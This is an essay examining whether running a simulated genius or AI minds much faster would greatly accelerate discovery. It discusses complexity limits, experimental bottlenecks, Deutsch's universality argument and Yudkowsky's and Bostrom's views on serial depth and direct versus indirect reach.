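If each added unit of difficulty doubles the number of possibilities to search, a machine that runs a thousand times faster can handle about 10 more units in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Bostrom's factor of ten million, from comparing neurons with processors, adds about 23 units. The same speedups help much more on problems whose difficulty grows more slowly. The table shows the largest problem each machine can solve in the time the original needs for one of size 100.

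| Steps needed for size n | Original | 1,000 times as fast | 10 million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| n² | 100 | 3,162 | 316,000 |
| n³ | 100 | 1,000 | 21,500 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | 110 | 123 |

The travelling salesman problem shows that an insight can help more than a thousandfold increase in speed. The problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Thirty cities allow about 4 × 10³⁰ routes. A computer that tried a billion routes a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe, and one a thousand times faster would still need about 10 times that age. But a method from 1962 finds the best way through each smaller group of cities and reuses the results. It takes about a trillion steps, or 16 minutes at a billion steps a second.

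Even with this method, each extra city slightly more than doubles the work, so a thousandfold speedup allows only nine more cities in the same time. Similarly, Einstein's shortcuts might make it possible to find some theories that no blind search would reach, but each further theory could still take much longer to find than the last.

Running a simulated genius a thousand times faster matters most for problems that would take the original person between one and a thousand working lives. If Einstein would have found a theory after 300 years, the simulation finds it in less than four months, but if he would have needed a million years, the simulation still needs a thousand. If each unit of difficulty doubles the time a problem takes, the problems that come within reach span only about 10 units. Nobody knows how many important discoveries are in that range. There could be many, because people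 have already made most of the easier ones and the next hardest may be only slightly out of reach.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says he doesn't expect a future in which each equal improvement takes exponentially more work and millions of artificial von Neumanns accomplish only a little more than one. As evidence, he notes that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits that this comparison is greatly oversimplified. The comparison also concerns improvements in the brain's design, which may bring larger returns than extra speed.

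### Einstein's later years

Einstein's life gives some evidence of what he would have done with more time. In 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years*, a physicist points out that Einstein worked for decades on a unified theory of physics and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress. Running a thousand times faster, he would have done three decades of this work in 11 days. The physicist doesn't think old age was to blame. Einstein had the right background, temperament and interests for relativity, and his experience with it then drew him towards a theory that wasn't going to work.

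The blog New Savanna compares the sped-up Einstein to a robot that digs for diamonds a thousand times faster than a human miner. If the robot digs in Vermont, where there are no diamonds, it will probably find nothing.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a related objection in the comments on Aaronson's first post. He imagined a mediocre scientist in 1910 who rejected special relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. If this scientist were run a thousand times faster, he would presumably write thousands of mediocre papers and make no great breakthroughs. Yet he might have done as well as Einstein on an intelligence test. Davis concluded that speed has little to do with what made Einstein exceptional. He accepted that a faster Einstein would have produced relativity within about a week, but saw no reason to be confident about what would have followed.

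Davis's example shows that speed can't give good judgement to someone who lacks it. Aaronson's example starts with someone who has it, but leaves open how long that judgement stays useful. The unified theory suggests that one person's judgement may stop being useful well before a thousand years have passed.

Aaronson replied that his argument doesn't need a lone genius, because a computer could simulate a community of great thinkers who talk to one another. 4gravitons agrees that the argument works with a community. Einstein working alone for a hundred years would not have produced the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, as physicists together did in that time. When one person's approach stops producing results, someone with a different background can take over.

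Davis objected that this is like filming all of human history and playing it back a thousand times faster. Things would happen sooner, he wrote, but "So what?" People living alongside such a community would see a large difference, because after a year it could be a thousand years ahead of them. Yudkowsky notes that much of what people can do now would have seemed like magic a thousand years ago. But people did not need new kinds of brains to gain those abilities, and the simulated community wouldn't need them to make similar progress.

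### Waiting for experiments

Amdahl's law also applies to Pinker's objection about experiments. If experiments account for half the time a field takes to advance, scientists who think a thousand times faster only double its pace. If experiments account for a tenth, the field advances almost ten times as fast. In 1919 astronomers tested general relativity by measuring how the sun's gravity bent starlight during a total eclipse. Such eclipses happen about every 18 months, so the simulated Einstein would experience about 1,500 years between them.

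Yudkowsky suggests judging how much a field depends on thinking by whether its instruments sit idle. Many laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which implies that the researchers, not the instruments, limit the pace. Astronomers and particle physicists use every available minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so faster thinking would do little to speed up their work. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme because it hardly needs instruments. Yudkowsky also expects that if slow instruments became the main obstacle, people or machines would put more effort into building faster ones, although that would take time too.

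Scientists may also overlook conclusions that existing evidence supports. Mateus Araújo, another commenter on Aaronson's post, argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have discovered it 43 years before Einstein did. That thinker would still have had to work out which assumptions of the time to give up.

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker and the physicist David Deutsch agree that the need for experiments makes runaway progress by an AI unlikely. They may be right about medicine and hardware. In 2022 Aaronson named three achievements that would convince him the future belonged more to AI than to people: proving the Riemann hypothesis, designing new fusion reactors from a vague description, and writing literary masterpieces by the thousand. The proof came four years later and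 needed no experiments, but a new reactor design would still have to be built and tested.

### Can people follow any thought a machine has?

Deutsch argues that there are no thoughts people are inherently unable to have. His argument begins with the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s. As Nielsen explains in *Interesting problems*, they defined a class of functions that they claimed were the ones a human mathematician could reasonably compute. A person with enough time and paper can therefore follow any computer program. Turing was uneasy about his case for their claim, because he thought all such arguments were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition" (quoted in Quanta Magazine, 2015).

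Deutsch grounded the idea in physics in 1985. In an article for the Oxford Martin School, he writes that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate anything that physical objects do. That includes what brains do, so the simulated Einstein is possible. Deutsch concludes that human brains differ from other computers only in speed, memory and the programs they run, and people can add speed and memory with tools.

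The forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be as far beyond people as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch says computers can help if people only lack speed or memory, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lacked something that no tool could supply, part of the world would be impossible to explain, and he compares believing this to believing in the supernatural.

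To simulate a brain by hand, "enough time and memory" would mean far more than any person has. At Bostrom's high estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain, a person doing one operation a second would need about 67 million waking lifetimes to complete one second of its thought. If the brain stores 50 terabytes, writing down its contents would take about 17 billion pages. Mistakes are less of an obstacle in principle. Someone who gets 1% of steps wrong could do each step three times and take the majority answer, which would triple the time but reduce the error rate to about 0.03% if the mistakes were independent.

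Deutsch accepts that practical limits exist. In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he says that people couldn't solve many travelling salesman problems within the age of the universe. He answers that whatever technology makes a machine think faster could also make people think faster.

A more serious difficulty is that someone can carry out the steps of a thought without understanding it. Yudkowsky imagines an immortal person who never gets bored and can't understand linear algebra. With an endless paper tape, this person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, and the simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person moving the pencil still wouldn't. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse could in principle do the same job, and no one would say that the mouse understood the mathematics.

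Deutsch thinks people are "universal explainers", who can come to understand anything that has an explanation, though he doesn't claim that following a program is enough for understanding. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, noted that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch attributed nearly all such differences to culture and interests, citing relatives who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat the twins alike in ways researchers haven't identified.

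That is possible, but he gave no evidence for it. Even if some people can't learn quantum computing, the best human minds might be able to understand anything. But the fact that a person can run any program doesn't show that the best minds can understand anything.

Adding hardware to the brain also leaves the question open. One reader of the forum post thought that a person whose brain grew gradually in this way might come to understand anything, but would be unable to explain it to their earlier self. The enlarged mind would then have an ability that an ordinary brain lacks.

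The argument from universality therefore counts against abilities that people would lack even with unlimited time and paper, but it doesn't rule out abilities that are new in practice or that people can't understand.

A sped-up Einstein could present a milder version of the same problem. A human brain could have each of his thoughts, but after 900 years they might depend on more background than anyone could learn in a lifetime. Teaching can greatly reduce the time needed, as it has for students who now learn in months the general relativity that took Einstein years to discover. No one knows whether it could do the same for nine centuries of work.

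### Discoveries that depend on earlier discoveries

A faster mind has more of a resource that Yudkowsky calls "serial causal depth." He defines time, in economic terms, as the ability of events to happen one after another. The twenty-first century differs from the eleventh because of a long series of discoveries, many of which depended on earlier ones. Someone had to discover electricity before anyone could invent the transistor. He notes that Intel hasn't doubled its number of researchers to get new chips twice as fast, which suggests that the company expects its best future ideas to depend on ideas it doesn't have yet.

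Yudkowsky compares the longest possible chains of events in human conversation and in a computer processor. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about 10¹² remarks. A processor from 2013 can carry out about 10¹⁴ steps in a day. He acknowledges that a processor's step achieves much less than a remark. But he includes error-free thinking "of great serial depth" among the abilities people seem to lack, and he suggests that minds may have important thresholds still to cross.

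Yudkowsky also argues that adding people is a poor substitute for adding time. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. The team played far better than its best members would have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the result much weaker evidence.

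Science is a larger example. Yudkowsky's impression is that it advanced no faster from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, despite having many more scientists. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. But such lists may include only the most famous advances of each period, regardless of how many others there were.

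If these figures are roughly right, there are at least two explanations. One is that research is serial, so extra scientists have to wait for the next result. Another reader, who works on graphene, said the first experiments were fairly simple and each later one was harder, because the simple ones had already been done. The other explanation, which the reader who counted the advances preferred, is that scientists can't keep up with one another's work.

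Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions too. People communicate slowly, take decades to train, and may hold on to old theories until they retire. He points out that AI systems needn't have these problems, since one system could copy its skills directly to another. So the evidence that extra people add little to science is weak evidence that extra machines would add little. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which 10,000 agents found within 88 hours, suggests that large groups of machines can work well together on at least some hard problems.

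Speed has one advantage over numbers, which is flexibility. A computer that can run one mind at a thousand times human speed can instead run a thousand different minds at normal speed by switching between them, if it has enough memory. A thousand ordinary computers usually can't combine to run one mind a thousand times faster, so they are limited to many shorter lines of thought rather than one long one.

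Even so, Yudkowsky doubts that faster hardware will be a main cause of rapid AI progress, and expects better algorithms to matter more. He thought otherwise at 17 and changed his mind over the next 16 years, but he estimates that the thinking this took would fit into about 20 days if done without interruption.

### Direct and indirect reach

Deutsch and Aaronson agree that Einstein's brain could run on a computer but emphasise very different things, and Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach helps explain why. A mind's direct reach covers the problems it can solve as it is. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could solve by first building a more capable mind. Bostrom claims that fast minds, qualitatively better minds and large groups of minds all have the same indirect reach, and that humanity shares it if people eventually create any of the three.

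Deutsch's argument is mainly about indirect reach, since he allows people to add whatever speed and memory they need. Questions about new abilities usually concern direct reach. For direct reach, Bostrom expects fast minds to do best on tasks with many steps that must happen in order, and groups to do best on problems that divide into parts or need many points of view. He thinks a qualitatively better mind could solve some problems that neither could solve in practice. As an example, he asks whether an office building full of hack writers could have produced anything as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone.

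Running the hack writers a thousand times faster might not help either. They could write many more drafts, but they would have to recognise which sentences were worth keeping. If they could do that reliably, speed might be enough to produce a masterpiece. Otherwise, they might have to spend the extra time learning to write better, or building a mind that already wrote better than they did.
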